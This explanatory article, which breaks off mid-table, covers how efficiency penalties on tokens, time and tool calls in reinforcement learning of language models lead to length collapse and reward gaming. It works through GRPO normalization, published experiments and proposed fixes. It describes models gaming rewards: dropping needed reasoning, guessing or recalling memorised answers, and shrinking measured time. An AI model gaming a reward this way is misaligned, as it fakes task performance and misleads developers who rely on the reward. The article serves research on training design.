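# How efficiency penalties on length, latency and compute get gamed during reinforcement learning

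## How a reward can charge a model for length, time and compute

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Developers use it to teach language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and operate other programs. The score mainly measures how well the model did the task, but some developers also lower it when an attempt uses many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), takes a long time, or makes many calls to outside tools. These efficiency penalties often make models more efficient, as developers intend. However, a model can also raise its score by reducing its measured use of tokens, time or tools without doing the task more efficiently. It can drop reasoning that it needed, move reasoning to a place where it isn't counted, or make the timer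 record less time than the attempt took.

### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token or action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. It might contain the reasoning and answer for a mathematics problem, or include hundreds of commands from a software agent. When the rollout ends, a program computes the *reward*, a single number. The reward's *quality term* scores whether the model did the task well, and its *cost term* penalizes the use of tokens, time, tool calls or other compute. A *length penalty* is a cost term that lowers the reward as the output gets longer.

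Whether a reward of 0.8 is good depends on the rewards that other attempts at the same problem receive. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward to get the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used way of computing it, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question (64 in DeepSeek's own run), and rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

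$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the group's rewards spread. Every token in the rollout receives this same value, so the step that cracked the problem and the padding around it get equal credit.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly amplify a small length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards hardly vary. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 1,010, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The rewards are 0.900, 0.900, 0.899 and 0.899, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two right answers, two wrong answers and no length penalty has the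 same advantages, so a ten-token difference pushes the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. Making the penalty ten times smaller would not change these advantages.

*FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, avoids this case by discarding any group whose rollouts all earned the same task reward, before counting the length penalty. Length then affects training only in groups where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

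### Why developers charge for length

An early disclosure came from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The team saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning. Performance improved with the length, but long reasoning made both training and use expensive, and people often did not like it. The team's remedy compares the responses to one problem with each other:

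$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\mathrm{len}_i - \mathrm{min\_len}}{\mathrm{max\_len} - \mathrm{min\_len}}$$

A correct response receives $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $\lambda_i$ or zero, whichever is lower, so it can be penalised for being long but not rewarded for being short. The team multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward. Because the team found that the penalty could slow early training, it switched the penalty on only after an initial period without it. If every response to a problem is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and the update favours the shorter ones.

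*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) argues that long reasoning is expensive to serve, and that a company that must match a competitor's offering may run at a loss. Shorter reasoning also reduces users' waiting time and carbon emissions.

Later disclosures show the same motives at larger scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) describes training that maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time, which Meta applies because it has to serve billions of users. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, Meta saw the model first improve by thinking longer, then reason in far fewer tokens, then lengthen its reasoning again and score even higher.

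MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), on the system behind the Chinese company's M2.5 model, describes a reward for finishing a task quickly relative to other attempts. MiniMax argues that an agent can often complete a task in several ways that take very different amounts of time, and that rewarding only correctness gives it no incentive to choose the fastest or to run steps in parallel. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to mark reasoning.

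### The forms a cost term takes

The simplest form subtracts the charge from the score:

$$R = q - \lambda L$$

Here $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Suppose accuracy rises with length and then levels off. The expected reward is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly $\lambda$ to the chance of a correct answer. That length is always short of the plateau, so maximizing the reward means losing some accuracy whenever $\lambda$ is above zero.

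A larger penalty can make stopping at once the best strategy. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a case that became famous on the Chinese internet. Researchers built a game in which AI-controlled wolves earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for each second before a catch. After 20,000 iterations of training, the wolves were getting worse at hunting because they had learned to run into the rock.

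Some arithmetic shows why, assuming a chase lasts 20 seconds. The wolf loses 2 points during the chase, so if it catches the sheep with probability $p$, it can expect $10p - 2$. Crashing into a nearby rock loses it about 1 point. A beginner that catches one sheep in twenty chases expects −1.5 and does better to crash, while a wolf that succeeds half the time expects +3 and does better to hunt. At this penalty, crashing is best only for poor hunters. If the penalty rises to 1 point per second and the nearest sheep is 12 seconds away, even a perfect hunter ends on −2, so every wolf does best to crash at once.

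A language model can end its episode at any moment by giving its answer, usually without a penalty for stopping early. Suppose that 4,000 tokens of reasoning give the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, and an immediate guess is right 5% of the time. If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and each token is penalized by 0.0001, the average reward is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 for reasoning and about 0.05 for guessing. This pressure can lead to *length collapse*, a drop in output length that also lowers accuracy.

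A common defence is to charge only correct answers, which makes a *correct-only penalty*. Arora and Zanette's version multiplies the charge by correctness:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \left(1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)\right)$$

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are taken over the correct responses to the same prompt, the function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Any correct rollout then scores higher than any wrong one. In the example above, a wrong attempt is no longer penalized for its 4,000 tokens. If a correct one still loses 0.40, the expected reward for reasoning is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, which is higher than the reward for guessing.

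This protection can fail on easier problems. Suppose a guess is right 70% of the time and full reasoning is right 95% of the time. With the same penalty, the expected reward is 0.57 for reasoning and about 0.70 for guessing. Arora and Zanette show that shortening responses need not reduce accuracy, but only in a simplified setting where the policy can learn any distribution over responses, including one that always gives the shortest right answer. A model that needs the reasoning to find the answer does not meet that condition.

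A correct answer can score higher than every wrong answer and still get a negative advantage. When all the rollouts in a group are correct, the length penalty puts the longest one below the group's average, and the update makes that correct answer less likely. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes weights normalized only among correct responses, which keep the signal for a correct answer positive at any length.

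Moderate penalties can work well. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model for only 100 steps. After training, it used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on the harder MATH set with a 1% loss in accuracy, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy.

Other designs calculate the penalty differently. *FrogNano* does not penalize the first $N$ tokens of a successful rollout. Beyond that, a rollout of $n$ tokens earns $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$, so each further doubling in length lowers the reward by the same amount. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies the accuracy reward by a factor that falls along a cosine curve as the output nears a budget and is zero beyond it. According to the paper, if the two terms were added instead, a correct but long answer would still earn the full accuracy reward. Multiplying them this way, however, means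 that a correct answer over budget earns no more than a wrong one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm that estimates how easy a prompt is from the share of rollouts that succeed and penalizes length more on easy prompts.

A *token limit* is blunter. It cuts off a rollout at a fixed length, and the rollout usually earns nothing:

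$$R = q \ \text{ if } L \le L_{\max}, \qquad R = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Developers disagree about how harshly to penalize a model for reaching a limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an overlong response −1, penalizing it more than a wrong answer. *FrogNano* gives half the reward to a rollout that solves the task but reaches a limit on context, turns or time. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) encourages short responses with a bonus rather than the cut-off. Correct answers receive the bonus if they are shorter than a target, such as 4,096 tokens, and the model rarely fills its 16,384-token window.

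Some rewards aim at a length instead of a minimum. For summaries, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

With a target of 200 tokens, summaries of 100 and 300 tokens both score 0.61, so a summary gains no reward for being shorter than the target. The target can also be included in the prompt. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that prompts the model to think for a given number of tokens and penalizes it for missing that number.

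A *speedup ratio* divides the old cost by the new one:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) applies this ratio to the tokens a model uses before and after training. For a model that writes fast code, $T$ would be the program's running time. The correctness score cannot exceed 1, but unless the developer caps the ratio, the reward grows without bound as the measured time approaches zero, whether the program became faster or the timer stopped working.

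### What the meters count

A reward can use token count as a proxy for the compute needed to generate text. The count is exact, easy to obtain and the same on any machine, but it tracks actual compute only loosely. Arora and Zanette point out that the compute needed for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. A fixed penalty per token is therefore too small for tokens near the end of a long output. The choice of which tokens to count also matters. *FrogNano* penalizes tokens in reasoning, ordinary prose and tool calls, but not in the text that tools send back, although the model has to process that text too.

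Time is closer to what a user notices. MiniMax's completion time covers generating tokens, waiting for tools and waiting for sub-agents (helper models to which the main model delegates work). But measured time also depends on things the policy does not control. Zhu and Li observe that latency depends so strongly on hardware, serving software and model size that most research on adaptive thinking leaves it out of its results. Requests can also wait in a queue while the training system is busy. *Avalon-M1* (2026) therefore estimates time in its analysis of how agents divide up work, counting output tokens at a fixed 19 per second and adding the measured running time of each tool call. It excludes the time an agent spends waiting for messages, which it treats as idle. This is reasonable for an analysis, but a reward that used the same rule would not penalize waiting.

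The trigger words in Mellum2's training are a more indirect proxy. They are used as a sign of reasoning leaking into what should be a direct answer, and each one reduces the reward for a correct rollout.

### Savings, gaming and failed training

A fall in measured resource use can be a *real saving*, meaning that the model uses less of the resource and does the task as well as before. Arora and Zanette's result on grade-school problems is an example. Their 1% loss in accuracy on MATH is a trade-off that the developer accepted when choosing $\alpha$, so it would be odd to call it an exploit.

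*Gaming* means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats what the reward was meant to encourage. A model could game Mellum2's penalty on trigger words by writing "on reflection" in place of "wait" and reasoning at the same length as before. The published figures suggest that the penalty instead shortened responses, which swapping synonyms would not have done. Late in training, rollouts on mathematics problems contained an average of 0.6 trigger words with the penalty and 7.3 without it, or 0.21 and 0.75 per thousand characters. Those numbers imply responses of very roughly 3,000 characters with the penalty and 10,000 without it.

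In *failed training*, a policy earns less reward than it did before, or less than it could easily earn, without any exploit. This can result from unstable updates, too few iterations or noise magnified by GRPO's division. The reward curve helps to distinguish failed training from gaming, because gaming raises the measured reward and failed training usually lowers it.

The wolf is partly an example of both. Crashing scored better than a beginner's failed chases, so the reward encouraged it. But one of the game's designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed the small number of iterations, and with more training the wolves learned to catch sheep under the same reward.

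## Reasoning models that stop reasoning under a length penalty

Several research teams have trained a reasoning model with a length penalty and found that its outputs first got shorter with no loss of accuracy, but that accuracy fell as training continued. By the end, the model writes a few hundred tokens where it used to write thousands, and it fails problems it could solve before. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by changing only the reward.

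### A controlled comparison

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Every run used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt, 1,200 training steps and a limit of 8,192 thinking tokens. In the main series of runs, a right answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. A second weight, β, made the reward for wrong answers also depend on length. The team ran the correct-only penalty, where β is zero, twice with different random seeds.

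Before this training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. The table gives accuracy and average tokens at later checkpoints.

| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
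| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, because all three runs with β above zero collapsed, even at a weight thirty times smaller than the bonus for right answers. This evidence is thin because one of the two correct-only runs also collapsed, and it stayed close to the 0.01 run until step 800. Even if every run had an even chance of collapsing, these three would all collapse one time in eight.

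The surviving run may just have been slower to collapse. All five runs have similar accuracy at similar lengths: 87–88% near 2,900 tokens, about 83% near 1,800, and below 70% under 1,500. The surviving run had only come down to 2,255 tokens when training stopped, and its accuracy had fallen 3.4 points in the last 200 steps. It had already failed on harder tests. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad-level problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, close to the 30–33% of three other methods that the team classed as collapsed. On AIME 2025, it solved three of the 30 problems, down from nine.

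### How a tiny weight gets full strength

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify a tiny penalty on wrong answers as well as on right ones. Suppose that all four rollouts for a hard problem are wrong, that they are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long, and that the reward charges $w$ per token. The average reward is $-2{,}500w$ and the standard deviation is about $1{,}118w$, so $w$ cancels:

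$$A_i = \frac{-wL_i + w\bar{L}}{w\,\sigma_L} = -\frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\sigma_L}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. The advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty, so the update makes the shortest wrong answer more likely.

In practice, a low enough weight does shrink the advantages, because training programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *APR* (2026), on penalizing redundant reasoning, notes that the weight stops mattering once the spread from length is much larger than this constant. If the constant is 0.000001 and the reward measures length as a fraction of 8,192 tokens, the weight would have to fall to about 0.000007 to halve the advantages in the example.

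The length penalty has much less effect in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. Suppose the answers of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens are right and earn 1 each, while the answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens are wrong and lose 0.01 times their length as a fraction of 8,192. The right answers get advantages of about +1, and the wrong ones get −0.998 and −1.002. The gap between the two wrong answers is 0.005, compared with 1.79 between answers of the same lengths in the all-wrong group. The difference between right and wrong answers now determines the standard deviation, so making the penalty's weight ten times smaller also makes the gap ten times smaller, as the developer intended.

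All-wrong groups are uncommon with 16 rollouts. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 2.8% of its groups will be all wrong. All-right groups are far more common for a strong model. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups will be all right. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight cancels in all-right groups by the same algebra. Penalizing only correct answers therefore removes the pressure from all-wrong groups but leaves it at full strength in all-right ones.

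A long right answer can get a negative advantage even when another answer in its group is wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group with 15 right answers out of 16. With Lee and colleagues' bonus of 0.3 and right answers averaging about 4,000 tokens, a right answer in that group would get a negative advantage if it were about 2,000 tokens longer than average.

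This could explain why a correct-only run collapsed. It also fits with what *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) reports, that training on overly easy problems makes reasoning length collapse quickly.

Lee and colleagues did not repeat a collapsing run without dividing by the standard deviation, which would have been the direct test. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports that test for a different small reward. Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a bonus for predicting their next observation. With the division, the agents became almost perfect at predicting and completed at most 1% of their tasks, whether the bonus was weighted at 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang removed only the division, they did about as well as agents trained without the bonus. The cancellation can therefore ruin a model,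 but it is still an inference that it does so when the small term is a length penalty.

### Errors in the published explanation

In a group of $G$ rollouts, a normalized advantage cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 for 16 rollouts. A rollout reaches that bound only when the other fifteen all have the same reward. The explosion that Lee and colleagues describe as the mechanism is therefore impossible. They argue that as the rollouts in an all-wrong group approach the same length, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow without limit.

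The paper analyses a group of two rollouts, for which its formula always gives an advantage of magnitude 1, however close the two lengths are. In the proof, the advantage becomes infinite because the standard deviation of the lengths shrinks while the difference between them stays fixed. This is impossible with two rollouts, since the standard deviation is always half the difference.

The division keeps the shortest rollout's advantage at full size until the lengths are practically identical. Without it, the effect of a per-token penalty would weaken as the rollouts converged on one length.

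Another of the paper's findings is evidence against an explosion. In runs that collapsed, the share of groups whose rewards were all equal rose above 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 0.35. This rise is a useful warning sign, but a group with equal rewards produces no update.

A more serious problem concerns the direction of the penalty. The analysis assumes that longer wrong answers earn less. The reward that the paper prints for the runs with β above zero gives a wrong answer of length $\ell$

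$$r_{\text{wrong}} = -\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the 8,192-token limit. With β at 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens loses 0.015, so the longer one scores higher. The appendix that lists the exact formulas repeats this version.

If the training code matches the printed formula, those three runs encouraged the model to make wrong answers longer, and the bonus for short right answers, which all five runs shared, more likely caused the collapse. This would fit the fact that the run with the largest β lasted longest, with 82.8% at step 800 against 62.8% and 65.4% for the smaller weights. If the code had the opposite sign, the strongest penalty on long wrong answers took the longest to do harm, which would be odd if the paper's account were right. With only one run per weight, though, the order could be due to chance.

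The published methods that the team tested for comparison do not settle the question. A uniform penalty subtracts up to 0.3 for length from right and wrong answers alike, and it ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. But the printed formula for GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and its accuracy ended even lower, at 55.8%, with 1,005 tokens.

Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods that applied a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that applied it only to correct answers or used a threshold. Those counts add up to 14, although the study describes 11 configurations. Repeated seeds might account for some of the difference.

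### Collapsed models can earn less reward

In Lee and colleagues' correct-only run, the model apparently received less reward once it stopped reasoning and made short guesses. Applying the reward formula to the second seed's MATH-500 results gives an average of about 1.05 at step 400 and 0.76 at step 1,200, excluding the constant reward for correct formatting. Rewards on the training problems may have differed, but a drop this large suggests failed training rather than gaming.

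A penalty that compares rollouts with each other can produce this result. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with what appears to be Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty, which measures each right answer against the average length of the right answers in its group. If every rollout becomes shorter, the average falls too, so the typical penalty stays about the same and a correct rollout still gains by being shorter than the other correct ones.

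Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. By the end of training, the model used 507 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 5,577. Its accuracy had dropped from 93.4% to 86.0% on that benchmark and from 74.1% to 32.1% on AIME 2024.

Other collapses do raise the measured reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a length reward that follows a cosine curve. The reward climbed steadily while the outputs shrank. On MATH-500, the model scored 63.4% with 291 tokens, while the same model trained without the length reward scored 78.2% with 536. The team interpreted sample outputs as a sign that the model had been reduced to recalling memorized answers.

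That is gaming, and a developer watching only the reward would have missed it. With ALP, another published penalty, the team saw reward and length fall together, as in failed training.

### Collapse without a length penalty

Models can also stop reasoning when the reward does not depend on length. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query is sensitive. They rewarded only the final label. After about 70 steps, Qwen2.5-7B began to shorten its reasoning, which fell from about 300 tokens to 170. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. They argue that answering directly improved faster during training than reasoning did, so the updates increasingly favoured direct answers.

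Dividing by the standard deviation does not seem to have caused this collapse, since Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, did hardly better, at 0.758. The choice of model mattered more, as Mistral-7B improved from 0.724 to 0.765 under the same GRPO training.

Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta saw the same pattern when they rewarded a model only for correctly labelling posts that break the rules (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, 2025). Its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no content before the "True" or "False" label. The measured rate of factual errors fell, but largely because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong.

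Responses also became very short in other kinds of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO drove responses to nearly zero length. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), models trained to resist social pressure from users began giving short, evasive completions, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. The remedy was to fine-tune the model on well-supported answers first, then penalize it for drifting far from them.

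Shortening is not always harmful. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model learned to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Its responses quickly became shorter when only the answer was rewarded. Adding a reward for format kept them long, but accuracy ended up about the same, so the extra text apparently contributed little. Lee and colleagues' run with no length penalty cut average length from 5,553 tokens to 4,091 and kept accuracy at 88.8%, though its hard limit on thinking tokens may have contributed to the reduction.

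A reward without a length term can favour short outputs in several ways. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right about half the time, and a reward for the final label gives no credit for the reasoning before it. Wrong answers may also be longer than right ones, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found for Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO, so making wrong answers less likely also makes long answers less likely.

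GRPO's usual loss also averages over the tokens of each response. With equal advantages, each token of a 100-token correct answer gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token correct answer. The averaging also penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less, so its overall effect can be to make responses shorter or longer.

Very hard problems add a further risk, because a lucky guess that is the only correct answer among 16 rollouts gets the largest possible advantage, +3.87. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem on which the model wrote the answer, 40, with no working and earned the full reward. Training on a single problem of this difficulty sometimes improved the model and sometimes made it worse.

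Reasoning can therefore collapse without a length penalty or a penalty on wrong answers. The more basic condition is that short outputs receive the reward often enough for training to reinforce them. A length penalty adds to the pressure toward short outputs, and GRPO's division can magnify its effect.

### How well the fixes work

Correct-only penalties help but are not enough, as Lee and colleagues' second seed and Dai and colleagues' baseline show. In *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Arora and Zanette's version lowered accuracy from 79% to 68% on logic puzzles involving two to eight people. In the DeepScaleR mathematics setting, it lowered the average from 47.2% to 35.5%.

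Yuan and colleagues' method, Short-RL, adds two conditions to the length penalty. It penalizes a correct answer for length only if the answer is more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct answer in its group (200 in the logic experiment). It also turns the penalty off whenever batch accuracy falls more than a set margin below its best level so far. On the logic puzzles, Short-RL reached 93% accuracy and used 535 tokens at the end of training, compared with 79% and 2,632 tokens without a penalty. On DeepScaleR, it kept accuracy at 48.0% and cut the final length from 3,072 tokens to 1,700.

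The 200-token allowance addresses the constant pressure to shorten responses. Once all the correct answers in a group are within the allowance, they earn the same reward. If the group has no wrong answers, length then has no further effect on it. When the team set the allowance to zero, responses became even shorter and accuracy dropped. Applying the penalty throughout training could also reduce accuracy.

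Delaying the length penalty may be enough on its own in some settings. Yuan and colleagues found that Kimi's penalty quickly made responses very short when applied from the start of training. When they applied it only after ordinary training had finished, the model scored 82% on the logic puzzles with 763 tokens. But the long first stage still uses as much compute as before.

Threshold penalties, which subtract a fixed amount from the reward when a response exceeds a set length, can still cause collapse under GRPO. Lee and colleagues argue that they are immune because the reward is flat on either side of the threshold, but GRPO compares the rewards of sampled rollouts and never uses the slope of the reward. In a group of four wrong answers, two below the threshold and two above it, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whatever the size of the penalty. A threshold is safer because the pressure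 to shorten ends once every rollout is below it, provided the threshold leaves enough room to reason.

Other methods adjust the penalty according to accuracy. Dai and colleagues' GRPO-λ applies it only to the most accurate 20% of groups in each batch and rewards the rest for correctness alone. Averaged over five tests, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.4% while length fell by 47%, and training was still stable at step 100. The penalty remains in the groups where GRPO's division amplifies it most, which suggests that amplification is not the whole cause of collapse. However, the method also limits the number of these groups, and 100 steps is a short test, since all of Lee and colleagues' runs still looked healthy on MATH-500 at step 400.

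Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, is a correct-only bonus that measures length against a budget set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, but never below 512 tokens. It also raises the weight of the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and lowers it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more.

After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction, and matched the original model's 55.3% on OlympiadBench. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results are much better than those of the surviving correct-only run, but they come from a single training run, and the weakness of the correct-only penalty only became clear with a second seed. The adjustable weight also cannot protect groups where every answer is correct, because there it never falls below 0.01 and cancels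 like any other weight.

Changing how the algorithm computes advantages addresses the cancellation itself. *APR* uses a training method that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, much as FrogNano's does. This makes the weight matter again, but it also removes the problems that the model solves every time, where shortening is probably safest.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes correctness and length separately, then applies the weights. In the example of four wrong answers, a weight of 0.01 would give advantages between about +0.013 and −0.013 before a final rescaling across the batch. In the paper's mathematics experiment, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Removing the standard deviation altogether worked less well. In a tool-calling test, the model trained that way matched GDPO's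 gains in correctness but did not learn the required format.

The team also found that a model may pursue an easy reward over a hard one even when the hard one has more weight. Giving the easy reward only when the model earns the hard one worked better than changing the weights. This is a reason to apply length penalties only to correct answers, even after fixing the normalization.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with a shared baseline. If wrong answers earn zero, they pull down the group's average for the length component. When four of 16 answers are right and those four average 4,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares each right answer's length with 1,000 tokens. This reduces the advantage of being right, but does not change the preference between short and long right answers.

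Their method, DDCA, computes separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other, then multiplies the result by the share of rollouts that were correct, so the length penalty is weak on hard problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy over four tests rose from 65.0% to 68.5% and average length fell from 6,612 tokens to 4,908. A standard length penalty under GRPO saved slightly more tokens, but average accuracy fell to 64.6%. It lost accuracy mainly on easy grade-school problems, where accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1% and length from 1,683 tokens to 421, as one would expect if the penalty were strongest when every rollout in a group is correct.

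DDCA seems to protect accuracy mainly by adjusting for difficulty. Without that adjustment, it scored 21.9% on AIME 2025 instead of 26.5%. Without the separate comparison of lengths, it still scored 25.4% but saved far fewer tokens.

Whether the penalty applies to steps or tokens may also matter. *Step-GRPO* (2026) penalizes reasoning steps relative to other rollouts instead of applying a fixed penalty per token. With this penalty, accuracy stayed near 82% while length fell from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000, whereas a fixed token penalty reduced accuracy to about 74%.

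Stopping training early is simpler than any of these. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, an earlier checkpoint of the run that later collapsed matched the original model's average accuracy of 81.9% with 45% fewer tokens. GRPO-λ was 1.5 points more accurate than that checkpoint and cut length by about 3 percentage points more. To find such a checkpoint, a developer has to test accuracy often and on hard problems. In Lee and colleagues' study, the surviving run still looked sound on MATH-500 after it had lost two-fifths of its score on OlympiadBench.

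## Token limits that teach models to answer before they are done

A token limit can make a model reason less even when the reward contains no length penalty. Tokens below the limit carry no penalty, but a rollout that needs even one more usually loses its whole reward, however sound its reasoning was. Every training run needs some limit to bound memory and time, so a developer can penalize long reasoning without intending to.

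### When guessing is the best policy

Suppose a model needs 6,000 tokens to reason through a problem and is then right 80% of the time, while an immediate guess is right 20% of the time. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, full reasoning never reaches an answer and gets a reward of 0, while guessing gets an average reward of 0.20. With a limit of 6,000 or more, full reasoning gets an average of 0.80.

In practice, attempts vary in length. Suppose complete attempts are spread evenly between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with the same chance of success at any length. The expected reward for reasoning is then 0.80 times the share of attempts that finish within the limit.

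| Limit | Attempts that finish | Reward for reasoning | Reward for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4,500 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The best policy switches from guessing to reasoning at 5,000 tokens, well below the average length of a full solution. Between 5,000 and 8,000 tokens, reasoning works better than guessing, but the model still gains by finishing sooner.

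Developers hope the model will find a third option, a shorter solution. If it could solve the problem in 3,900 tokens with a 60% chance of success, that would beat guessing under any limit in the table. But training can only reinforce what the model tries. When the limit cuts off every rollout in a group, all of them earn zero and GRPO makes no update. If the model guesses in one rollout out of 100, about 3% of groups of 16 will contain a lucky guess. That guess gets an advantage of +3.87, and the other 15 rollouts get −0.26 each. The model can learn only from lucky guesses on this problem until it samples a complete short solution.

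Those negative advantages also penalize sound reasoning. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this could happen by cutting a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rollouts of up to 8,000 tokens down to 4,000 and regrading them. About 29% of the previously correct responses now failed, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the last steps before it.

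### Shortening a model with nothing but a limit

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a token limit deliberately to shorten reasoning. The prompt stated the limit, and the reward depended only on giving a correct answer within it. *ThinkPrune* either trained once at a fixed limit or lowered the limit in stages, then tested every model with room for 32,768 tokens. The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests.

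| Model | Original | Limit of 2,000 | Limits of 4,000, 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
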